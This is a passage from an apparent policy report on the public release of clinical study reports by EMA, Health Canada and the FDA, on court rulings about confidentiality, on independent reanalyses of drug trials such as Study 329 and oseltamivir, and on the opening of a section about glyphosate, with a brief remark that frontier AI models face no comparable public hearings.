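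On 30 July, the day after the deramiocel meeting, the same committee discussed RP1, a modified virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. Everyone in the main trial had received RP1 with an existing cancer drug, so the FDA could not tell which had shrunk the tumours. Replimune, the company behind RP1, reported that 33.6% of patients had responded. FDA staff used stricter rules and got 15.7%, as Rao reported in the second part of *The FDA AdComm Reboot*. Members voted 10 to 3 that the results were meaningful, and a week later the FDA approved the treatment. The label gives a response rate of 24.2%, so a doctor who read only the label would not know that the company and FDA staff had reached such different figures.

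The RP1 meeting also shows how much control the FDA has over a committee. Only two of the 14 voting members on its roster belonged to the standing committee, according to BioCentury's *FDA built advisory committee around Replimune controversies* (2026). The FDA brought in the others for their knowledge of melanoma, trial design and radiology. This is a sensible way to get relevant expertise, but it means the agency chooses the drug, the questions and most of the people who answer them.

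On 30 September 2026, under an acting commissioner, the FDA began a national search for new committee members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work.

Frontier AI models do not appear to go through a comparable public stage. Neither the EU's AI Office nor the US testing centre CAISI is known to hold public hearings where outside experts question the developer about a particular model. If government testers doubt a developer's results, the public has no scheduled opportunity to learn of it before the model's release.

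## How full clinical study reports came to be released

Outsiders need the clinical study report to check what approval packages and advisory committee papers say about a trial, but no major regulator routinely released these reports before 2010. Europe and Canada now release them routinely, while the United States tried it with one drug and stopped.

### Release on request, then by default

In 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, two researchers in Copenhagen, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for study reports on two slimming drugs. EMA refused, to protect the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, and the Ombudsman sided with them in 2010. EMA gave in, and that November it adopted a policy that let people request any document it held, including study reports.

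In January 2011, a team reviewing flu drugs for Cochrane, an international network that pools the evidence on medical treatments, asked for the clinical study reports on oseltamivir (Tamiflu). Four months later it had 16 unredacted reports totaling 25,453 pages, according to *Open data 5 years on*. Later requests took longer and produced smaller batches.

In 2013 the drug companies AbbVie and InterMune sued to stop EMA from releasing reports on their medicines, and a judge blocked release while the cases were pending. AbbVie dropped its case the following year after EMA agreed to some redactions, so the courts still had not decided whether a study report was confidential.

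Meanwhile, EMA was preparing to publish reports without waiting for requests. Its board adopted Policy 0070 on 2 October 2014. The policy covers applications for EU-wide approval submitted from January 2015. EMA publishes the clinical overview, clinical summaries and study reports, along with each trial's protocol, a blank copy of the form used to record patients' details, and the statistical methods. It does so even if it recommends against the medicine or the company withdraws the application.

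The first reports went online on 20 October 2016. Over the next year EMA published 54 dossiers on 50 medicines, according to its *Clinical data publication*. In December 2018 it suspended the programme because it had to move from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote. The pandemic prolonged the suspension, although EMA made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.

Publication resumed in September 2023 for medicines with new active substances. In May 2025 EMA extended it to other new medicines and to new forms and new uses of existing medicines. Generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) are still not covered. In 2025 EMA published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures, about as many as in 2024, according to EMA's *Communication and stakeholders*. The documents totalled 2,439,274 pages.

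The suspension left a gap of nearly five years, in which EMA assessed many medicines without publishing their reports. In *Clinical data publication*, Quigley (2024) set out EMA's proposal to publish a file from this backlog only once someone requested it. Working through all the files in order would take too many staff. The proposal is a reasonable way to limit the work, but files that nobody requests would stay unpublished.

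### The PTC and MSD judgments

Cases brought by two companies took the question that AbbVie's case had left open to the EU's highest court. PTC Therapeutics sells Translarna for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. According to European Biotechnology's *EU General Court rejects industry's confidentiality claims*, another drug company, which EMA did not name, asked for one of PTC's study reports in 2015. EMA decided to release it with some redactions, but PTC argued that the entire report was confidential. MSD Animal Health made the same argument about toxicology reports on its veterinary medicine.

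Both companies lost in the EU's General Court in 2018 and appealed to the Court of Justice. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, took a view closer to the companies'. Bore (2020) notes in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* that this opinion surprised many observers. On 22 January 2020 the Court disagreed with the Advocate General and dismissed both appeals.

The companies mainly argued that EMA should have presumed the reports confidential as a class. The Court replied that an EU body may use such a presumption to save itself work but never has to, so EMA was free to review the reports passage by passage, as it had done.

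The Court then explained what a company must show to keep a passage secret. If a report has a paragraph on an unusual way of measuring a protein in patients' blood, for example, the company must identify that paragraph and explain what the information is, what it is for, how much it covers, and how its release could foreseeably do concrete harm to the business. A general warning that rivals might misuse the report is not enough.

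The company must also explain all this before EMA decides. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), judges assess EMA's decision on the information it had when it decided. PTC had not explained the risk or pointed to particular passages in time, and the General Court was entitled to treat witness statements that arrived after EMA's decisions as irrelevant.

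EU law gives the maker of a new medicine several years in which generic manufacturers may not rely on its data. The companies also argued that releasing a report during those years would interfere with EMA's future decisions on generics. The Court answered that those decisions would be separate from the ones to which these reports belonged, which EMA had already made.

EMA (2020) welcomed the judgments as confirmation that transparency must be the rule. That is a generous reading of the first point, because the Court left the presumption of confidentiality optional, and a more secretive EMA could still try to use it.

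### How a report reaches the website

On day 121 of its assessment of a medicine, EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish under Policy 0070. The company has 14 days to object and must name the pages it considers out of scope and say why, according to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025).

The company next prepares a version that marks every proposed redaction. For a new medicine, it must submit this within 30 days of the opinion from EMA's committee. It justifies each commercial redaction separately in a table. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2017) lists the grounds on which EMA turns redactions down:

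- the information is already public
- it contains nothing innovative
- the public interest favours disclosure
- the company's justification is missing, too thin or beside the point

EMA's review takes up to 84 days. The company then submits a final version that follows EMA's conclusions, and EMA aims to publish it within 120 days of the committee's opinion. A black box with a red label covers commercial information and a light blue box covers personal data, so readers can tell which type of information is hidden.

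EMA accepts few commercial redactions. In the programme's first year it accepted them on 134 of 1.3 million pages, or about 0.01%, according to ICON's *Preparing for EMA policy 0070* (2024). ICON is a contractor for drug companies, so it has no obvious reason to understate the figure.

To protect patients, the company removes names and addresses or replaces them with codes. It also has to deal with details that could together identify someone, such as age, country and a rare side effect. Health Canada and EMA both use a threshold of 0.09 for the risk that a reader identifies a patient. If *k* people share the same combination of details, a reader who knows that combination has a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right person. A group of 11 therefore gives a risk of 1/11, or about 0.09.

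If a report mentions a 34-year-old woman from Lisbon who had a seizure, and only one person fits that description, her risk of being re-identified is 1. The company could lower the risk by changing her age to "30–39" and her city to "southern Europe", and blurring such details further until at least 11 people match. It may have to remove nearly everything if it counts only the participants in one small trial, but it can leave far more in if it counts all similar patients in the region. Rare diseases are difficult because there may be few similar patients anywhere.

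Companies may either calculate the risk or rate it as high, medium or low from facts such as the rarity of the disease and the number of hospitals. In 2025 companies used only ratings in 40 of the 92 procedures and only calculations in 31, according to EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026). Health Canada prefers calculation because it is more precise and usually preserves more useful data. Companies in Europe, which most often use ratings, may therefore be withholding more information than privacy requires.

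Readers also have to accept conditions. EMA requires them to log in, and they choose between viewing the files on screen and downloading them. Health Canada asks them only to click on an agreement, which bans selling the files, using them to support an application to market a medicine anywhere in the world, and trying to identify patients.

### What stays out

The largest omission is patient-level data. From the start, Policy 0070 included a second phase that was to cover individual patients' records. EMA said in 2017 that it would carry out this phase "at a later stage", but it still publishes only reports. Readers can follow a company's analysis in these reports but cannot redo it, as with the posted SPARTAN report.

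Canada also leaves these records out. *Transparency too little, too late?* identifies a possible way round this in existing Canadian law. Companies would give Health Canada anonymised records from completed trials, and Health Canada would pass them to eligible researchers who promised to protect patients' privacy.

Manufacturing details and animal studies normally stay confidential too. EMA has made an exception for the COVID-19 vaccines Comirnaty and Spikevax. In 2025 it published 209 documents about them, including measurements of residual DNA and some other quality information.

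EMA cannot publish a trial that nobody submitted to it, as can happen when a university tests an approved medicine. Policy 0070 does not cover medicines that companies license country by country. It also excludes applications from before 2015, including those for many commonly prescribed drugs. A researcher who wants documents from these older applications has to request them under the 2010 policy. At the end of 2025, EMA had 421 access requests that it had not started processing.

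### Canada changes the definition

Canada was more secretive at first. Health Canada treated all trial data from companies as confidential and would not release it, even under the country's access-to-information law, unless the company agreed, according to *Quality and Quantity of Information in Summary Basis of Decision Documents*.

In 2014 Canada's Parliament passed the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act, usually called Vanessa's Law after Vanessa Young, a 15-year-old who died in 2000 after taking the stomach drug cisapride. The law allows the health minister to give confidential business information, without asking the company, to people who work to protect or promote public health. It also lets the government set by regulation when such information stops being confidential.

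Peter Doshi, who had worked on the Cochrane review of flu drugs, tested the first of these powers. He asked Health Canada for trial data on two of those drugs and on human papillomavirus vaccines. Health Canada would provide the data only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused. A researcher who finds a safety problem can do little to protect the public if such an agreement prevents him from publishing the evidence. In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court found it unreasonable to demand these agreements routinely and ordered Health Canada to release the data.

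Health Canada had already begun work on the second power. Its *Public Release of Clinical Information in Drug Submissions and Medical Device Applications* (2017) proposed that trial information should stop being confidential once Health Canada had made its final decision on a product. Regulations to that effect came into force in early 2019.

Canada's rules on releasing clinical study reports let a company redact two kinds of information. The first is results it did not use to support the application, such as an early sign that the drug might treat a second disease. The second is tests or methods that only it uses. The company must justify each redaction, and Health Canada decides whether to allow it.

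Canada's rule is stricter than Europe's harm test. A Canadian applicant could prove that publishing its main trial results would cost it millions and still have no grounds to stop publication. The regulator also doesn't have to argue about harm over every paragraph.

Health Canada normally starts the process on the day of its decision and aims to publish within 120 days. The company has the first 60 days to prepare its files. In the programme's first two years, the typical wait after a decision was about five months, while in Europe it had been well over a year. Health Canada also accepts files that a company has already redacted for EMA, so some companies can avoid doing the work twice.

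Unlike EMA's policy, the Canadian regulations cover medical devices in the two highest risk classes. People have been able to request files on these devices since 2019, and Health Canada planned to begin publishing them routinely in 2021. By April that year, it had published two on its own initiative and 20 in response to requests.

### The American exception

The FDA's pilot, in which only Janssen took part, ended on 26 March 2020. Janet Woodcock, then head of the agency's drug centre, named cost as one of its lessons. Brennan (2020) reported in *FDA Ends CSR Pilot, Plots New Approach for Disclosing Study Reports* that companies and regulators were redacting nearly identical documents several times to meet different countries' standards.

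Woodcock suggested an international library run by an independent organisation. Companies would automatically publish their clinical summaries and an index of study reports, and would prepare full reports only on request. This would cut the cost, since most reports would probably find few readers. But companies could choose to follow each region's own rules instead of joining the library, and the United States' rules required almost nothing. A voluntary pilot had attracted only one company, so many seemed unlikely to join. The FDA still had no policy of sharing study reports when *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* reviewed the subject.

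Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, used the Freedom of Information Act to seek records on eteplirsen, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had approved the drug in 2016 after Woodcock overruled staff who found the evidence too weak. The agency gave Seife many records but redacted parts of them, and Sarepta joined Seife's lawsuit to defend the redactions.

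In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York agreed with Seife that the harm requirement added in 2016 applies to exemption 4, so the FDA had to show that disclosure would foreseeably harm Sarepta's commercial or financial interests. But the court ruled against Seife because it found that the FDA and Sarepta had shown that competitors could use the details to develop rival drugs, which met the requirement.

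*Seife* and the PTC case each concerned a Duchenne drug, and both courts asked about foreseeable commercial harm. They reached opposite results partly because Sarepta supplied a specific explanation of that harm, whereas PTC had not given EMA one in time. The cases also began differently, since PTC had to sue to stop EMA from releasing its report, whereas Seife had to sue because the FDA had decided to withhold the file. Few researchers have the money or patience to sue. When one group requested the FDA's files on two hepatitis C drugs in 2014, getting them took about two and a half years, several appeals and a lawsuit.

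### Who reads the reports

Few researchers seem to use study reports, although some who did have made important findings. In the survey *The use of clinical study reports*, 20 of 160 people who write systematic reviews had requested or used such documents, and 133 had never considered it. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* describes a similar survey of Cochrane authors in 2016, in which 10% of respondents had requested or used regulatory data. Only 156 of 7,181 people replied, and they were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't, so the true share may well have been lower.

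Two thirds of the Cochrane authors who had used the data reported obstacles. Some could not download or print the files, and others lacked the experience to interpret such long documents.

These surveys predate Canada's programme and Europe's restart. Visits to EMA's website rose in 2024 and then levelled off. Anyone in the world may ask Health Canada for an old file, but it had processed only 70 requests by April 2021.

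Requests to EMA under its 2010 policy come from a different group of requesters. The table shows who asked for documents of any kind in 2025 and how many pages EMA released to each group that year.

| Who asked | Requests | Pages released |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 336 | 68,333 |
| Academics and research institutes | 137 | 19,895 |
| Consultants | 86 | 48,697 |
| Lawyers | 65 | 18,734 |
| Patients and consumers | 47 | 11,395 |
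| Health professionals | 29 | 30,395 |
| Media | 11 | 4,282 |
| Others | 21 | 5,999 |

### Did release harm the companies?

Drug companies feared that competitors would copy published study reports and use them to win approval in other countries, according to *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*. After the 2020 judgments, EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, said that responsible data sharing also had to maintain "incentives for investment in biomedical research". It gave no estimate of how much investment was at risk.

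The prediction about rivals was partly right. Drug companies are the biggest users of EMA's access policy, and a drug company requested PTC's report. A competitor can learn from such documents which trial designs EMA accepted and which side effects to look out for, and that may shorten the first company's lead. The same information may also spare patients from joining a badly designed trial.

There is less sign of serious damage. The 134 pages are some evidence of this, since companies had strong reason to point out passages that would hurt them but seldom persuaded EMA. But EMA was judging its own policy, so this is not an independent measure of harm.

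If rivals were regularly using copied study reports to win approvals, companies would probably still be fighting over those reports in court. Three companies had confidentiality cases against EMA in 2025, all over other documents. Teva wanted EMA to withhold more of its scientific advice on an iron treatment. Mylan challenged the release of a periodic safety report and later dropped the case. Biohaven tried to stop EMA from publishing the agency's assessment of a medicine that Biohaven had withdrawn, citing an ongoing patent dispute.

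The claim about investment is much harder to test. Spending on drug research depends on prices, interest rates and scientific luck, and nobody can observe what companies would have spent if the reports had stayed confidential. Companies have kept applying to EMA, whose 2025 releases covered 49 applications for new medicines. This shows only that they value the European market more than secrecy, because they usually have no other way to sell a new medicine throughout the EU.

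The clearest burden so far has been preparing the files. Somebody has to check millions of pages for personal details, and the same trial may need different redactions for different regulators. EMA's programme stopped for nearly five years because the agency was short of resources, not because any trade secrets had leaked. EMA and Health Canada are now aligning their deadlines, document lists and anonymisation reports to reduce duplication.

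## What independent reanalysis of trial data has found

A reanalysis is a new analysis of a study's data or reports by people who did not run the study. A handful have become famous, and these mostly did not find that drug companies had deceived the regulators. Doctors can learn about a trial from a journal article, the company's claims or the regulator's summary, and a reanalysis may contradict the article while agreeing with the regulator.

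Independent analyses of 74 antidepressant trials and of a notorious trial of paroxetine in teenagers found that the journal articles were misleading. The FDA had judged the evidence more soberly. Work on the flu drug oseltamivir contradicted the manufacturer's claims and the official European product information, but agreed with the FDA's label. Work on reboxetine, an antidepressant sold in Europe, contradicted the published articles and raised doubts about its approval by national regulators, though the FDA had turned it down. In all four cases the FDA had taken the more cautious view before the independent researchers published, but the journals that doctors read had not reported it.

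### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, had once reviewed drugs for the FDA and knew what its files contained. The reviews are a good basis for comparison because a company must register with the FDA every trial it means to use in an application, name the main outcome in advance and report the result. The FDA's files therefore include these trials even if they fail and the company doesn't publish them.

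The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. Turner's team searched for an article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the company, eventually by certified letter. Few articles had a stated main outcome, so the team used the first comparison with placebo in the results.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
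|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. It judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, so leaving out the 23 unpublished trials raises the share to 73%. The journals also presented 11 unsuccessful trials as successes, which brought the apparent successes to 48 of 51, or 94%. Omitting trials and presenting unsuccessful ones as successes therefore contributed about equally to the increase from 51% to 94%.

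In all 11 recast trials, the planned main result was not statistically significant. Two articles mentioned it but gave a better result more prominence, and nine left it out.

The team also measured how much the drugs helped, using a standard effect size, which is the difference between the average scores on drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across all 74 trials, the effect size was 0.31 using the FDA's figures. For the published trials alone, it was 0.37 using the FDA's figures and 0.41 using those in the articles. The articles therefore made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's figures for all the trials did.

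Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials, so the articles had exaggerated a real benefit. The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that combined several trials, so some of the 23 trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in print in that form.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials, which included 13,747 patients in total, to be positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Journals reported seven of the other 15 (47%) as failures, compared with 11% for the older trials by the paper's count. Six were never published, including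 five trials of vilazodone.

Each of the remaining two trials, both of desvenlafaxine, had failed on its own. The company published them only as a pooled analysis, which did not handle dropouts by the planned method and was positive. When Turner's team pooled the FDA's figures for the two trials, the effect was 0.10 and not significant.

For the newer drugs, the effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, a gap half as large as the one for the older drugs. The gap disappeared when the team kept only doses the FDA had clearly approved, but those are the doses that did well in trials, so this comparison excludes much of what companies had reason to hide. Journals reported every trial of the two newest drugs faithfully. Trial registration and the 2007 law on reporting results probably helped, and the bad publicity may have too, but four drugs are too few to separate the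 causes.

### Oseltamivir

Before the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu. The US health department expected it to keep people out of hospital and save lives. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most claims of these benefits to a single 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's trials with the company's support.

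The FDA knew of the same ten trials and concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications such as pneumonia. It made Roche say so on the label and cited the company for claiming otherwise. The European product information, however, reported a highly significant reduction in complications, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. The FDA never publicly challenged the other US agencies that were making bolder claims than its label allowed.

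Doshi's Cochrane team decided to work from clinical study reports instead of journal articles. In December 2009 Roche promised full reports on the ten trials within days. It then handed over about 3,200 pages and refused the rest, for reasons that kept changing. For example, it told the team that reviewing detailed information was the regulators' job. Yet the European Medicines Agency did not have the full study reports for at least 15 trials either, apparently because it had never asked for them.

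*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. It included 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. Adults who took the drug began to feel better 16.8 hours sooner, after 6.3 days instead of 7. The review found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Pneumonia seemed to be less common by one percentage point, but mostly in trials that relied on unverified reports. The difference was not significant in trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. About one extra patient in 22 vomited when taking the drug.

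A year later, Dobson and colleagues published a rival analysis in *The Lancet*, using patient-level data from nine trials of 4,328 adults. A foundation that Roche had supported paid for it. Dobson's team found that, among patients with confirmed flu, 4.9% of those on oseltamivir developed a chest complication that needed antibiotics, compared with 8.7% of those on placebo. Hospital admission rates were 0.6% and 1.7%, respectively.

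The two teams differed largely over whom to count. Dobson's main analysis covered only people whose laboratory tests confirmed flu, which makes sense if the drug works against the virus. Cochrane counted everyone who entered the trials, because a doctor treating a feverish patient often doesn't know whether it is flu. Cochrane also suspected that oseltamivir lowers the antibody levels that some of these tests rely on. If so, the "confirmed" patients in the drug and placebo groups would not be comparable. Researchers could run either analysis with patient-level data, but they could not determine from the data which was right.

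In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, a reply to Doshi's article, the European regulators Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012) supported wider access but warned that it could also lead to misleading analyses and unfounded health scares. The oseltamivir case partly supports their warning, since the outside researchers did not settle the dispute. But while the data stayed closed, they could not even identify what the disagreement was about.

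By 2016 both sides of the debate over oseltamivir accepted that it shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy adults, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. The review noted that no randomised trials could be pooled to measure the effect on severe outcomes. Observational studies suggested fewer deaths among severely ill patients given the drug, so the review still recommended stockpiling it. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved oseltamivir from the core to the complementary part of its essential medicines list.

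### Reboxetine

Several European countries approved Pfizer's antidepressant reboxetine in 1997, but the FDA declined to. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the public health insurance system, later asked Pfizer for the trial reports. Pfizer supplied them only after an intense public debate, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

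Dirk Eyding and colleagues at IQWiG published an analysis of the antidepressant reboxetine in the *BMJ* in 2010. It covered 13 trials with 4,098 patients, and the data on 74% of those patients had never been published. Across all the trials, reboxetine was not significantly better than placebo and was worse than the most widely used type of antidepressant. The published data had overstated its advantage over placebo by up to 115% and understated its harms. In 2011 Germany's public insurers stopped paying for the drug.

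The bias in the published reboxetine evidence was far larger than the one-third inflation in Turner's trials. But IQWiG's finding that reboxetine was not significantly better than placebo does not show that the drug is useless. A much larger pooled analysis in 2018, *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, covered 522 trials and 116,477 patients. It found that all 21 drugs, including reboxetine, worked better than placebo, though reboxetine was among the least effective and patients were less likely to stay on it. IQWiG's reanalysis is most convincing as a correction of the published articles. It cannot show that the regulators who approved reboxetine more than a decade earlier misread the evidence they had.

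### Study 329

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, gave 275 depressed adolescents a placebo, paroxetine (Paxil) or an older antidepressant. A 2001 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* presented paroxetine as safe and effective for adolescents with depression. An internal company document shows that staff knew the trial had not demonstrated this and thought admitting it would hurt sales.

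In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud. The company settled for $2.5 million and promised to make its trial data accessible. GSK had told the FDA that its trial of paroxetine in teenagers with depression was negative, and the FDA agreed. The agency never approved the drug for that use, and in 2004 it required a prominent warning about suicidal behaviour on all antidepressants. It had therefore acted on the problem long before independent researchers reanalysed the data.

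Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published that reanalysis in the *BMJ* in 2015, as part of an initiative to restore unpublished or misreported trials. They followed the original protocol and found that scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, which was not a significant difference.

To study harms, Le Noury's team read the case report forms, on which clinic staff had recorded each patient's progress. The team had these forms for 34% of the participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. The company's records listed some suicidal behaviour under vaguer labels such as "mood lability". The team counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, whereas the article had reported five. Deciding what counts involves judgement, and the team already had a poor opinion of the article, but the forms give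 readers specific evidence to argue about.

The journal did not retract the article. The lawyer George Murgatroyd sued the academy that owns the journal and the journal's publisher, Elsevier. Shortly afterwards, on 30 September 2025, the academy added an online notice of concern, according to Gizmodo. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reported that other papers had cited the article 451 times. Jon Jureidini, one of the reanalysts, said that some of these citations were favourable. A judge has since dismissed Murgatroyd's attempt to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026).

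A more recent dispute concerns STAR\*D, a publicly funded American trial that tried one treatment after another on people whose depression had not lifted. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring STAR\*D*, argue that the trial's main publications departed from the planned analysis. Earlier reanalyses had found lower remission rates than those publications did, and estimated that between 3.1% and 8.4% of patients recovered and were still well after a year. The new paper applies the planned analysis to patients who added a second drug to the antidepressant citalopram. STAR\*D's investigators have rejected the earlier reanalyses, mainly because of the patients those reanalyses leave out. The dispute concerns only journal articles, since the trial was not part of a company's application to a regulator.

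### Trials that held up

Many reanalyses agree with the original, and these attract little attention. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, asked for the data behind 37 trials in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both require data sharing. They received usable data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. In two more they found small discrepancies, including an error in the statistical code, but reached the same conclusion. They could not attempt the remaining reanalysis because the article did not describe its methods well enough.

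Most of those trials had no industry money, so they are weak evidence about drug approvals. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, listed 292 main studies behind medicines that the EU approved after favourable opinions in 2017 to 2019. They drew 62 at random and asked the companies for patient-level data. They published their methods before they began. The person who redid the calculations worked from the protocol and data, without seeing the company's report, its analysis plan or any article about the trial.

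Data arrived for ten of the 62 trials, after a median wait of 253 days. Reanalysis confirmed the conclusions of all ten. For five of them, the team had to check its first results against the company's plan before accepting that they matched the original results. In one of these five, a trial about relapse on the antidepressant esketamine, the reanalyst had mistakenly included six people whom the trial had never randomised. The team needed a list from the company to find the error.

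The team also found that the article on another esketamine trial presented its results too favourably. The higher dose had failed, so under the trial's rules the company should not have tested the lower dose. The article reported the lower dose's result anyway and called the study supportive evidence. The figures were sound, so checking them alone would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers who obtain trial data seldom use them to check the original result. Siebert and colleagues counted 88 publications based on data from three large sharing platforms, and only three were reanalyses. One was the work on Study 329, one suggested that a trial of lung drugs had overstated its treatment's effect, and one upheld a trial of a heart procedure. In a 2026 case study, *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, several teams reproduced the same trial. This was feasible but took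 the teams a great deal of time, and a clinician and a coordinator from the original trial helped them understand the data.

### Why the famous cases give no error rate

Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, searched for all published reanalyses of patient-level data from randomised trials and found 37. Thirteen of these (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original about which patients to treat or how many. In Stanford's press release, *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, Conger (2014) generalised this to published trials, stating that reanalysis could change the conclusions of as many as a third of them.

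The 37 reanalyses were not chosen at random, so they don't show how often trials in general are wrong. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 trials are badly wrong. If researchers hear rumours about 12 of the bad trials and 8 sound ones, and reanalyse those 20, they will find that 60% are wrong, although the true rate is 2%. Study 329 is an extreme case of this selection, since a state had sued over it a decade before the *BMJ* paper. Journals may also prefer to publish reanalyses that overturn a result.

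Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from teams with no link to the original authors. Of the 13 that changed the original conclusions, nine suggested treating more patients, three suggested treating different patients, and only one suggested treating fewer. Most of the 13 were therefore unlike the reanalysis of Study 329.

A reliable error rate requires a random sample and data for nearly all of it. Siebert's team drew a random sample of 62 trials but got data for only 16% of them, so the share that would hold up could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. All ten trials the team reanalysed held up, but that would happen about 6% of the time even if one trial in four were wrong. This calculation assumes the ten were typical, but companies may be more willing to share data from trials they are sure of.

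Companies said that follow-up was still running in 13 of the 52 missing trials and cited confidentiality for nine. Pfizer turned down one request for lack of scientific merit, although independent experts had already reviewed the research plan for a journal. Forty of the 52 trials belonged to companies with a policy of sharing data. The reasons for refusal don't show whether the missing trials would hold up under reanalysis, so nobody knows how often the main trials behind drug approvals would fail one. The little direct evidence is reassuring about their main results but provides almost no information about side effects.

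### What each finding required

Turner's team could expose the bias in the journals without using patient records because the FDA had already judged each trial and the team could obtain the agency's reviews. Other findings required documents with more detail about individual patients.

| Finding | What it contradicted | Document it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only half of 74 antidepressant trials were positive | Journal articles | FDA reviews |
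| Weak evidence that oseltamivir prevents complications | Roche's claims and the European product information | Study reports |
| Reboxetine not significantly better than placebo in 13 trials | Journal articles | Study reports, many on unpublished data |
| Paroxetine not significantly better than placebo in Study 329 | Journal article | Protocol and study report |
| More suicidal behaviour on paroxetine than reported | Journal article and the company's labels | Case report forms |
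| Conclusions of ten trials behind EU approvals held up | Nothing | Patient-level data and protocols |

A regulator's review alone can reveal a missing trial or a switched outcome, if the regulator noticed and recorded it. The FDA's label for oseltamivir already contained the main conclusion. The study reports added the reasons for it, such as how loosely the trials had defined pneumonia. They also included serious adverse events from trials whose journal articles had mentioned none.

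IQWiG compared study reports with journal articles and registry entries across 16 of its assessments. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items needed to judge a trial's methods and results, while journal articles did so for 46% and registry entries for 51%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

Patient-level data let Dobson's team try a different calculation. But the company has usually cleaned such data and categorized every event before outsiders receive them. Naudet and colleagues point out that their reanalyses started from data prepared this way and so had little chance of reaching a different conclusion. A team with only the final database for Study 329 could have reproduced the company's count of suicidal events exactly and repeated its mistake.

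Even case report forms are only copies of the hospital's own notes.

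## Glyphosate and the EU's rules on opening food-safety studies

Companies that want to sell pesticides, food additives or genetically modified crops in the EU also have to submit a dossier of studies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the science, and the European Commission and the member states decide on approval. Until 2021 most of the studies stayed confidential. EFSA now publishes them near the start of its assessment, much earlier than the European Medicines Agency publishes trial reports. The change followed a long dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup.

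### Two answers in 2015

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its experts found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

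A common explanation is that IARC assessed hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while EFSA assessed risk, meaning how likely harm is at the doses people receive. IARC assesses only hazards. EFSA also assesses risks, so it calculated how much glyphosate a person could safely consume every day for life. In studies of pregnant rabbits, a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight had caused no harm. EFSA divided this by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people, which gave an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person.

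But this explains only part of the disagreement. EFSA's conclusion about cancer was also about hazard, so the two bodies contradicted each other on that question.

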